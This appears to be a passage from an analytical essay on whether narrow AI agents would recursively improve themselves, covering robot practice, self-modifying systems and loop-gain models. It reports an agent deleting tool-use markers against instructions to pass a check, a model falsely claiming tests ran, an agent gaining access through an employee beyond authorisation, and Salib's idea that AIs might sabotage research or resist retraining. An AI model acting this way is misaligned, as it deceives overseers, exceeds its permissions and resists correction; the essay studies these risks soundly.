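The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a further study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, which was 14.7 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). One likely reason is that the AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation would do.

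These differences are large, and the donations show that the effect extended beyond questionnaire answers. But the conversations took place in writing, where a canvasser's voice and presence have no effect. The participants also gave up only part of a £1 bonus, whereas a technician who bypasses a lock because a chatbot asked might lose their job. Success with small donations is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to riskier requests.

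Many of the requests that would help a narrow agent are small, however, and need no unusual persuasive skill. The greenhouse agent might e-mail the night worker to ask for a valve in the second greenhouse to be opened, and the worker, who is used to acting on its messages, might do it. It is then less clear whether the agent was granted this access or obtained it for itself. The company approved the e-mail account but not this use of it, and the worker who agreed had no authority to give away the neighbour's water. The weak conclusion depends on whether anyone entitled to allow the action had done so, which the worker's agreement doesn't establish.

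### Why physical practice is slow

A physical loop takes longer than a digital one because each trial lasts as long as the physical task. The fleet's robots take two to three minutes to pack a phone, and somebody must then empty the box and put every part back. Physical Intelligence allowed ten minutes for each box, so a round of 960 attempts could have taken up to 160 robot-hours, not counting resets.

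Better thinking does little to shorten laboratory trials that involve long waits. Suppose a round takes 20 hours of incubation and 4 hours of design and analysis. A model that did the design and analysis instantly would cut the round from 24 hours to 20, making it only 1.2 times as fast. To make faster progress, the agent would have to find a quicker test or learn more from each round.

Real projects also lose time between trials. GPT-5 completed only six rounds in six months, which is long enough for more than 200 consecutive 20-hour incubations. Much of the remaining time presumably went to running thousands of recipes in each round and to staff work such as preparing cell extract and buying ingredients, whose delivery a model can do little to speed up.

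Machines also wear out and break. A robot that breaks its wrist needs a new one, unlike a program that crashes in a test, which can start again from a saved copy. *WCM* (2026), a paper on training robots by reward, cites possible damage to the arm and its motors as one reason to avoid on-policy training, which learns only from the current model's attempts and so needs fresh trials after every update. The researchers instead chose methods that could reuse older recordings, and set hardware limits to prevent damage.

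Errors can also hurt people, so physical trials need a person present who can stop the robot. In the first Project Fetch experiment, one team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. An agent that needed supervision for every trial could practise only when a supervisor was available.

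Simulation avoids these delays, but an agent that practises in a simulation may learn things that are false outside it. Liu and Du (2026), in *WiSI*, studied agents that rewrite their own programs and rely on a wireless link to a remote computer to interpret their camera images. On a congested network, programs that had improved under perfect connections succeeded in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 77.2% for programs that had improved under realistic connections.

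One inspection task shows how the difference arose. The program that had improved on a perfect network kept sending full-size pictures, and all 17 of its attempts timed out. The other program had learned to send smaller or cropped pictures, and all five of its uploads arrived. The first program had never used a slow connection while it was improving, so it had not learned to send less data.

### Fleets and simulated practice

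Defenders of premise 3 can reply that robots don't have to learn one at a time. One robot's improvement can reach every other robot as a software update, and a hundred robots can collect as much data in an hour as one would in four days. Laboratories already benefit from parallel work. If Ginkgo had tested GPT-5's recipes one after another, at 20 hours each, it would have needed about 67 years.

The fleet experiment supports this reply. The researchers kept the collection time per robot fixed, so a larger fleet supplied more data. The success rate at packing phones was 86.7% after training with 16 robots and 98.3% after training with 96. With eight robots, performance fell below the starting level at both packing phones and assembling a stool, perhaps because they had not collected enough examples of success to match the different ways of failing.

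A large fleet can keep working when individual robots fail. In the run with 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The researchers restarted only the affected robot while the others carried on, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. If each fault had halted the whole fleet, doubling the number of robots would have roughly doubled the share of time lost, because faults would have occurred twice as often.

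However, parallel practice has a limit that faster hardware alone won't remove. Ninety-six robots can make 96 attempts in three minutes, but each attempt still takes three minutes. If an agent must see the results of one round before it can plan the next, a bigger fleet gives it more information per round but doesn't reduce the minimum time a round takes. The larger fleet also needed more people to judge attempts and reset tables, even though it needed no new demonstrations. An agent may be able to copy its own software in minutes, but somebody has to build, pay for and house every extra robot.

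Simulation can supply much of the missing practice. RoboCat, for example, learned from a mixture of real and simulated robot arms. For some tasks, the simulation only has to get a few important features right. Liu and Du found that a simplified network model worked about as well as one that described the signal throughout the building, as long as the simplified model reproduced the statistics of connection speeds.

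It is hard to know in advance which features a simulation must include. An agent could try a thousand watering schedules overnight in a simulated greenhouse. But if the simulation left out that wet leaves spread blight, the agent might choose a schedule that produced a record simulated crop but caused disease in the real greenhouse. It could correct the simulation after seeing the real leaves, but that would take a growing season.

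## How an agent can improve itself, and whether it would choose to

An agent that corrects its own simulation has already improved itself slightly. Premise 4 is that an agent can use what it gains to improve itself, and would choose to. There is good evidence that agents can improve themselves, because several research groups have built agents that improve their own software or weights. But people decided that those agents should try, so we know much less about whether an agent would choose to.

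### What an agent can change

The greenhouse agent could change at least eight things about itself, listed here roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| What changes | Greenhouse example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Noting that valve 7 sticks in cold weather | A file it can write to |
| Instructions | Adding a rule to open valve 7 early on cold days | Permission to edit its instructions |
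| Tools | Writing a program that spots blight in photographs | Somewhere to run its own programs |
| Scaffold | Having a second copy of the model check each plan | Access to the software around the model |
| Training data | Choosing which past seasons to learn from | Records, and a say in what the training uses |
| Weights | Retraining its model on those seasons | The weights, processors and time |
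| Computing power | Renting a faster server | An account and money |
| Successors | Training a new agent to run the greenhouse | Most of the above, and authority to hand over the valves |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* contrasts changes to an agent's weights with changes to its scaffold, which includes its memory, instructions and tools. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, but weight changes last and can help with many different tasks. The greenhouse agent can delete a mistaken note at once, but it can undo a bad round of training only if it has a saved copy of the old weights and permission to load it.

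Shallow changes also require less access. A company that rents a language model often cannot alter the weights, but its agent may be able to write notes and programs from the first day. Computing power doesn't fit neatly into the order, because it can be hard to get even though a faster server may leave the agent's software and weights unchanged.

### Who sets the test

An agent that changes itself also has to find out whether the change helped. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the new version had a higher expected score. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic agents. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules for solving problems, worked without proofs because its user judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern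 Agentic Systems*, its success depended heavily on that user.

Most current systems use automatic tests, and who controls them matters a great deal. In *CARE*, a report on customer-service agents, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) distinguish improvement against fixed outside criteria from improvement in which the system can also change the mechanisms that govern it. Suppose the greenhouse agent retrains its forecasting program and the company checks the forecasts against next month's temperatures. A better score then means better forecasts for that month. But if the agent can decide which days count, it can raise the score by leaving out the frosty ones.

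A fixed test covers only the tasks somebody put into it, and once the agent passes them all, the score can no longer guide further changes.

An agent can also change how it improves itself while still being judged by the same test. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Both improved in more than one domain.

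### One cycle of self-modification

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up on proofs and tested each change on programming tasks. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them. The agent can rewrite its scaffold but not the model's weights. The system also keeps an archive of every working version, and each cycle has four steps:

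1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts the test tasks and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is its number of working children, its chance of selection is proportional to:

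w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth. The system is therefore about ten times less likely to pick the weaker agent, but it still might. Picking weaker agents can help because some later have strong descendants. In the best agent's line of descent, performance fell twice before it reached its highest level.

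One child agent replaced the original editing tool, which could only overwrite a whole file. The new tool swapped one exact piece of text for another, and made no change if the text to be replaced was missing or appeared more than once. Many later improvements built on this version. The change is modest, but it shows how one self-improvement can make further improvements easier, since a better editing tool also helps an agent edit its own code.

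After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve fixing real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs", the fees for using the language models.

Testing is a large part of such costs, because chance affects every score. Each child first tried 10 tasks and then, if it could still edit code, another 50. Only the strongest versions went on to 200. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will typically score 6 or 7 percentage points above or below 50% on a sample of 60, and 3 or 4 points above or below on a sample of 200. A child that beats its parent by three points may therefore just have been lucky. An agent would need on the order of 10,000 tasks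 to confirm a one-point improvement.

People supplied the language model, the first agent, the tests, the computing power and the isolated environment. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not edit. To measure the contribution of self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 for the full system. Letting improved agents make the modifications may account for the other 11. The archive mattered even more, since the system reached only 23.0% when each new version replaced the last.

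With the unchanging improver, gains tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, but it is unclear whether it would have continued after 80 cycles.

Many of the improvements carried over to another benchmark or model, though unevenly. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. But the same model gained only 1.2 points from the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot. All of these tests involved programming, so they don't show that the agents became better at anything else.

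One run also produced a clear case of an agent gaming its measure. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. The scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. A hidden checking program then searched the model's own prose for these markers, because their presence there would show that the model was imitating tool use.

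One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking program then had nothing to find, so the agent could pass without changing the test, and the fault remained. Another agent in the same run scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Agents gamed the test more often when they could see the checking program, but the first agent did so even though the program was hidden.

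### Changing the weights as well

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Hexo Labs that can change a model's weights as well as its scaffold. One language model, gpt-oss-120b, does the task, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads full records of its attempts. Claude then either rewrites the scaffold or picks a training method and starts a training run. Hebbar and colleagues tried the system on three tasks: matching Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges, writing a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein shapes, and filling gaps in measurements of gene activity.

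| Task and measure | Start | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, share correct | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Protein calculation, running time in microseconds | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Gene activity, quality score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The gains from scaffold changes levelled off on all three tasks, and Claude then switched to training. This suggests an agent may still gain from one kind of change after reaching the limit of another. Hebbar and colleagues give only the best result after training, so the gains from training may have levelled off too.

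Two of the results deserve some caution. On the criminal cases, training rewarded the model for writing programs that scored well on the test cases, so the 70.1% may partly reflect a good fit to those particular cases. On gene activity, the trained model added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues present this as knowledge that scaffold changes had never produced. But a programmer could add the same two lines to a scaffold in a minute, so the result shows that the earlier search missed them, not that the weights had to change.

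Hebbar and colleagues trained and scored the system on one task at a time, so their results give no evidence that the gains carried over to other tasks. The system is also less recursive than the term "self-improving" suggests, because Claude made every improvement and stayed the same throughout. For example, improving the classifier of criminal cases did not make Claude a better engineer. As a next step, they propose training the model that chooses the improvements.

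Jiang and colleagues describe customer-service agents that are closer to the greenhouse case, because they do a narrow job for real customers. The agents answer questions and handle refunds for a food-delivery service that the Chinese company Meituan runs in seven regions. Meituan wanted to replace a rented model, GPT-5.4, with its own smaller model. It first trained its model on records of the old system's conversations, then let it serve some customers and learn from its own failures.

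An outside language model looks for failures in these conversations and works out whether the agent or one of its tools was at fault. If the agent was at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision and creates a correction. The agent's model then acts as both student and teacher. The student makes the decision again with no extra information. The teacher is given the diagnosis and the correction, and assigns probabilities to the student's possible words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to decide as it would have if the mistake had been explained beforehand.

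Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Success in simulated conversations rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, which left little room for further gains. User satisfaction started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and was 0.3 and then 1.7 points above it for the last two versions, so it had not clearly levelled off. All these measures come from the same food-delivery service, so they don't show how the agent would do at other work.

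The training method mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on the same small set of corrections, its performance collapsed. Another standard method, which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, taught the model to pass customers to human staff immediately, and the model succeeded in only 15.1% of simulated cases. An agent that retrained itself without careful tests could easily make itself worse.

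Meituan's agent supplies its own experience and its own teacher, but the outside model finds its mistakes and a person approves each release. Meituan also updates the simulated test when the company's policies change. The agent never decides whether to improve. Like the robots that learn from their own attempts, it can be part of a self-improvement loop without having self-improvement as a goal.

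### Why an agent might refuse

Salib applies the standard case for fearing advanced AI to an AI that is considering whether to improve itself. He accepts three of its premises: Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, his instrumental convergence thesis, and the claim that it is hard to give a more capable system the goal you want. If these premises give people reason to fear a more capable AI, they also give a less capable AI reason to fear it.

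His example is an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, because that hardware contains steel. Giving the new AI the paperclip objective instead would not solve the problem if each AI gets credit only for its own paperclips, because the two would compete for the same metal and the stronger one would win. Developers usually do reward an AI for what it does itself.

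The two could share a single objective that counts every paperclip. Salib replies that an AI may not value the objective its developers wrote. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI can learn to value something that only coincided with the reward. In one experiment he describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

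In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is quicker and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure because it didn't value bending metal. The first AI also could not simply copy its goals into the successor, because learned goals are spread across billions of weights and nobody can yet read them reliably.

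Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which the strong can take whatever the weak own. People are ranked by strength s from 0 to 1, and those at strength s hold resources f(s). An AI can raise its own strength to y at a cost of c(y), so it chooses y to maximise the paperclips it can make from:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

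If each round of self-improvement brings in 10 units of resources and uses 4, the AI should continue until it is stronger than everyone else. This is the reasoning in the usual story of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that to gain power it has to employ one that specialises in gaining power. Once that specialist is stronger than its employer, it can take the employer's resources too, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would rather make some paperclips than none, so it never switches the specialist on.

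An agent could try to design a specialist that hands over what it gains and then shuts down. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it might keep itself running and continue to gather power.

Salib doubts Gans's two main assumptions, which are that AIs can improve only through narrower helpers and that they cannot solve the problem of controlling those helpers. Current systems only partly support the first. In SIA, Claude improves a separate model, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine each agent edits its own code and needs no specialist helper. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he doesn't try to settle whether one can.

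Even if both assumptions hold, his result doesn't rule out most of the loop. In his model, the paperclip AI will employ an AI that does research, because a researcher has no power to seize anything and its employer can withhold resources from it. The greenhouse agent would therefore refuse to build an AI that takes the neighbours' heat by force, but would be willing to build one that improves its forecasts. Research and power are also harder to separate in practice than in the model, since an AI that studies how to make better software may also learn how to break into other people's computers.

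### Passing on a simple objective

A narrow objective should be easier to pass on to a successor than a complicated set of values. The greenhouse agent's objective is one number, which doesn't depend on which agent opens the valves. A successor with the same objective would not be a rival, so this part of Salib's argument fails for the greenhouse agent.

His argument about learned goals is harder to answer. Suppose training rewarded the agent for large harvests, which always came from plants with thick leaves, and the agent came to value thick leaves. An improved version might discover that cutting leaves off raises the harvest. The company would welcome that, but the old agent would have a reason to prevent the change if it could foresee it.

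How likely this is depends on the kind of change. If a company states the task in writing, an agent that adds a note or a tool changes neither the written task nor the weights it uses to interpret that task. A badly worded note could still shift its goal by leading it to read the task differently, but the agent can inspect and delete the note. Retraining changes the weights, and a new model may interpret the same written task differently. Salib's argument is strong for successors and retraining, but much weaker for notes, tools and most other parts of the scaffold.

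### More speed and more copies

Moving to a faster computer seems unlikely to change an agent's goal, and Salib calls it a limited and fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement. But Salib also gives two reasons it might be riskier than it seems. An AI might have to do something as complicated as building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. And a mind that ran much faster would face such different choices that it might develop new priorities.

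The chance that people would notice is a reason to expect the attempt to fail, but it doesn't make the agent less interested in trying. This objection also assumes a very ambitious improvement, when the greenhouse agent can rent a faster server with an account and a credit card. A faster server need not change the agent's priorities, because a program that reads the same sensors and finishes its calculations in half the time will make the same decisions sooner. Extra speed might affect the priorities of a system that keeps learning from its experience, but the worry is weak for a model with fixed weights.

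Exact copies are a little riskier. Salib points out that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that copies may compete if each pursues its own results. Ten copies of the greenhouse agent that all work toward the same total harvest would have no reason to compete, but they might still repeat one another's actions, such as opening the same valve.

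### Agents that never consider the danger

Fear can keep an agent from improving itself only if the agent recognises the danger. Salib accepts this, so he compares three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the danger an improved version poses, and ensuring that this version shares one's goals. An agent that can improve itself before it recognises the danger will start and later stop, unless it has already learned how to pass on its goals and so has no need to stop.

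He expects agents to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can pass on their goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a more capable system. GPT-4 could already explain the danger but did not seem very good at AI research. He therefore predicts that progress would stall at about human level if the decision were left to AIs. Continued progress driven by people would not refute this prediction.

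However, an agent that can explain a danger when asked may not think of it in the middle of a job. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent received the change to its own code as an ordinary programming task. The tests determined what counted as better, so the agent didn't need to understand its goals. An outside score like this gives an agent a dimension along which to improve itself, which Salib argues an agent unaware of its goals lacks.

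In a note, he excludes narrow, unaware systems that people use to improve AI, although he calls them a serious danger. This exclusion keeps his argument consistent but makes it less relevant to agents with one task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, SIA and Meituan's agent all improved because people had set up the process, so an agent's reluctance had little chance to affect the outcome. He also rates the danger as moderate or high if self-improvement proves easier than recognising its risks, which could happen if agents improve themselves during ordinary work.

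An agent that did recognise the danger might not be safe either. Salib suggests that such AIs could cooperate to stop people from building better ones, for instance by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. The greenhouse agent's reasons for refusing to retrain itself would also lead it to resist retraining by the company.

### How much risk would be worth taking

An agent that recognises the danger may still decide that the improvement is worth it. Suppose the greenhouse agent expects to grow 100 tonnes as it is. An improved version would grow 120 tonnes if it kept the goal, but only 40 if its goal had changed. If q is the probability that the goal survives, the agent should improve itself when:

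120q + 40(1 − q) > 100

This is true when q is above 0.75. If the improved version would grow only 104 tonnes, q has to be above 0.94, so a small improvement may not justify even a small risk.

The answer is very different if the agent can undo a mistake. Suppose it can restore the old version within days, so that a failed change still leaves a harvest of 98 tonnes. The 120-tonne improvement is then worth trying whenever q is above 0.09. This favours scaffold changes, which are easy to reverse, but the calculation assumes that somebody notices when the goal has changed and that the new version lets them restore the old one. A company that keeps old versions and tests new ones before release makes self-improvement safer for itself, which also gives the agent less reason to refuse.

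### The timing problem

These calculations assume that the agent judges every future version of itself by its current goal. Keeping final goals unchanged was one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, but in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rational agents must do so. They argue that instrumental rationality requires only that agents take suitable means to the goals they have, and that giving up a goal does not violate this requirement.

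Suppose the greenhouse agent's goal changes at noon from growing tomatoes to growing cucumbers. It works to grow tomatoes until noon and cucumbers afterward. It never neglects the means to its current goal, so it is never instrumentally irrational.

The argument works well when an agent simply drops a goal, but it is less convincing when the agent has to prepare the change. If the agent starts a training run at eleven that will make it prefer cucumbers at noon, it still wants tomatoes at eleven but expects the run to reduce the tomato harvest. An agent that maximises the expected tomato harvest each time it makes a decision would start the run only if it expected enough extra tomatoes to make up for the risk.

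If the timing argument succeeds even here, Salib can no longer say that a rational agent must refuse to be retrained whenever its goal might change. His argument about separate successors still holds, because the original agent still exists and still wants tomatoes when its successor diverts the water to cucumbers. The timing argument removes one obstacle to premise 4, but it gives an agent no positive reason to improve itself. If it is correct, agents would also be easier to correct, since an agent with no need to protect its goal has less reason to resist when the company decides to change it.

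## When repeated gains grow and when they die out

Suppose the greenhouse agent can improve itself and has no reason to refuse. Premise 5 is that each gain makes the next one large enough for the loop to grow. Whether this holds depends on the loop gain, the ratio of each improvement to the one before.

### Adding up the rounds

Call the first improvement g and the loop gain r. If r stays the same, the later improvements are rg, r²g, r³g and so on. The total is:

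S = g + rg + r²g + r³g + …

If r is below one, multiplying every term by r gives the same list without its first entry. So rS = S − g, which rearranges to:

S = g/(1 − r)

If the first gain g is 4 tonnes and the loop gain r is 0.6, the next three gains are 2.4, 1.44 and 0.86 tonnes. The total approaches 10 tonnes, or 2.5g, and more than nine tenths of it comes in the first five rounds. If r is above one, the total grows without limit. When r is 1.1, the gains double in size about every seven rounds.

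A loop that dies out can still produce a large total gain. At a constant loop gain of 0.9, the total is ten times the first improvement, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. If the loop gain changes from round to round, the total can grow without limit even when the loop gain stays below one. For example, if each round gains 4 tonnes divided by the round number, the first four gains are 4, 2, 1.33 and 1 tonnes. The loop gains are then 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, and they continue to approach one without reaching it. The total grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent would need more than 12,000 rounds to gain 40 tonnes.

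The value of r also depends on the unit we use to measure gains. If a program's speed doubles every year, each year's gain in speed is twice the last, so r is 2. If we count doublings instead, the gain is one doubling every year, so r is 1.

### Two loops that feed each other

Data and ways to act form two loops, and each can help the other. Suppose we measure the gains from both in tonnes of extra harvest. In each cycle, each loop's new gain is 0.6 of its own last gain plus 0.5 of the other's. Without that link, either loop would die out, since its loop gain would be 0.6. Suppose the agent starts with a 1-tonne gain from data and none from new ways to act.

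| Cycle | Gain from data | Gain from ways to act | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 1.331 |

Each tonne gained in one loop leads to 0.6 tonnes in the same loop and 0.5 in the other in the next cycle, so the combined gain grows by 10% a cycle. The difference between the two gains shrinks to a tenth of its size each cycle, so they soon become almost equal. The four numbers (0.6 twice and 0.5 twice) form a square grid called a matrix, and the factors 1.1 and 0.1 are its eigenvalues. The larger eigenvalue determines what happens in the long run, because whatever the smaller one multiplies soon becomes negligible.

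If each loop adds only 0.3 of the other's gain, every tonne leads to 0.9 tonnes in the next cycle and both loops die out. The first tonne still leads to a total of 10 tonnes, compared with 2.5 from the data loop alone. If the cross-effect is above 0.4, the gains grow with each cycle. These numbers are invented, and a small change in them can reverse the result.

Each loop also has to help the other. If the two cross-effects are b and c, the larger eigenvalue is 0.6 + √(bc). With cross-effects of 0.8 and 0.1, it is about 0.88, so the loops die out even though one strongly helps the other. For example, leaf cameras might help the agent decide where to spray, but spraying produces few new pictures.

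*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the same calculation to AI laboratories. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can sustain growth even if none of them could alone, because each one's advances make the others more productive.

### What lowers the gain for a narrow task

A greenhouse's physical limits can make an agent's gains shrink even while the agent keeps improving. Suppose sunlight limits the harvest to 160 tonnes and the agent starts at 100. It closes 20% of the gap in the first round, and the share of the remaining gap it closes grows by half each round. Its gains are 12, 14.4, 15.1 and 12.5 tonnes, leaving a gap of 6 tonnes. The loop gain, the ratio of each gain to the one before, starts at 1.2 and falls below one by the fourth round.

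An agent near the ceiling might still read another folder for a few kilos if doing so had no downside, just as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips. But gains that small wouldn't justify buying cameras or servers, and even a slight penalty would outweigh them.

More data usually bring diminishing returns well before the ceiling. If the agent estimates a temperature by averaging independent readings, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. Doubling the readings each round cuts the error from 1 degree to 0.71, then to 0.5, then to 0.35. Each reduction is about 0.71 times the previous one, so the gains die out even though the agent's data grow exponentially.

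Burtsev combines such effects in a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, half of that survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder, R is (3% × 0.5) / 2% = 0.75. As progress nears a fixed ceiling, σ rises without limit and R falls towards zero. A new method can raise the ceiling and start another period of growth.

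Improvement can also stall at whichever step the agent can't speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to cause "growth spurts" in AI. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second, training will still take at least 50 hours, so it can become at most twice as fast. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will work quickly at first and then run out of apples it can reach.

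The length of a cycle limits how fast a loop can grow. In Burtsev's model, improvements can grow by at most a factor of R in the time one takes to feed back into further work, however quickly everything else happens. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, they grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year. If the agent has to wait a year for each harvest, the limit is 1.5. So even if a loop that depends on slow physical trials has a loop gain above one, the company could still have several seasons to notice the growth.

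### An objective with no ceiling

Profit isn't capped the way the sunlight on a roof is. If the company told the agent to maximise profit, the agent could propose a second greenhouse once the first was full, then a packing plant. It could also use the profit to fund the next round. If every €100 the agent spends brings back €110, and it may reinvest all of it, the loop gain is 1.1.

AI companies already have a loop of this kind, in which better models bring in revenue that buys computing power and data for training still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that adding this economic loop to the research loop can push their combined strength above one even when neither loop would exceed one alone. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025,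 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

This acceleration may come from Anthropic's growing share of the total rather than from a strengthening loop. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so overall growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster. For example, if one firm earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors, not customers. A company can therefore expand for years on the expectation of a loop that has yet to pay for itself.

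The other limits still apply to an agent that pursues profit. As the greenhouse company sells more tomatoes, their price falls, and at some point spending €100 may bring in only €95. The agent could switch to other products, but only if it had the ability and authority to run a different business. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for agents that are allowed to reinvest their earnings and can switch to another source of income when one declines.

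### Fire and feedback

Kokotajlo, who wrote *P₂B* with Kumar, compares agents with fire. Burning wood gives off heat that sets more wood alight, and an agent can use data, money and influence to get more of all three. He doesn't think this always requires planning, because a system that imitates other people's successes can do something similar, though less well. He then imagines a magical fire that spreads slightly better than ordinary fire. If a wizard lights a little of it in one corner of a burning city, it will usually end up burning more of the city than the ordinary fire. He argues that a small advantage in gathering resources will likewise eventually become a very large one.

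The arithmetic supports this if both agents keep growing. If one agent's resources grow by 10% a cycle and another's by 12%, the second will overtake the first in about 380 cycles even if it starts with a thousandth as much. But either agent might stop growing before then, just as many sparks land on wood without setting it alight. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the city might burn down before the better fire can spread, and he presents his theory as an early version supported by analogies rather than proof. The fire analogy also leaves out deliberate responses to growth, such as a company cancelling an agent's account when it sees the agent's spending rise.

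Worley's essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* borrows from control theory the distinction between open-loop systems, which act without taking account of the results, and closed-loop systems, which observe the results and adjust. Worley argues that closed-loop AI is more dangerous because it can optimise itself, whereas an open-loop system needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person a chance to object. He proposes restricting AI systems that can change their behaviour without a person in the training process, and guesses that this might make us 20% safer.

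He also lists several problems with the proposal. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop if each receives the other's output. A language model with fixed weights can still adjust through its memory. An open-loop system that people improve is also part of a closed loop and could still become dangerous.

One commenter replied that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep it safe by limiting how far and how fast the system can change anything. Worley's distinction leaves out such limits. An agent needs feedback to improve itself without help, because otherwise it can't tell which changes worked. But a thermostat also has feedback, and uses it to return a room to the same temperature every time. To know whether a closed loop will grow, we also need to know what it can change and how strongly each change affects the next. A company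 can limit the changes directly. If it allows the agent to add at most two sensors a month, the number added each month can't keep growing, however useful the sensors are. This works as long as the agent can't get around the limit.

### How strongly AI research compounds

Researchers have mostly measured compounding in AI research itself, where each model can help to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, the loop sustains itself if:

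return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The first factor is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. (An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to reach the same capability.) The last factor is about 6.5, so algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%.

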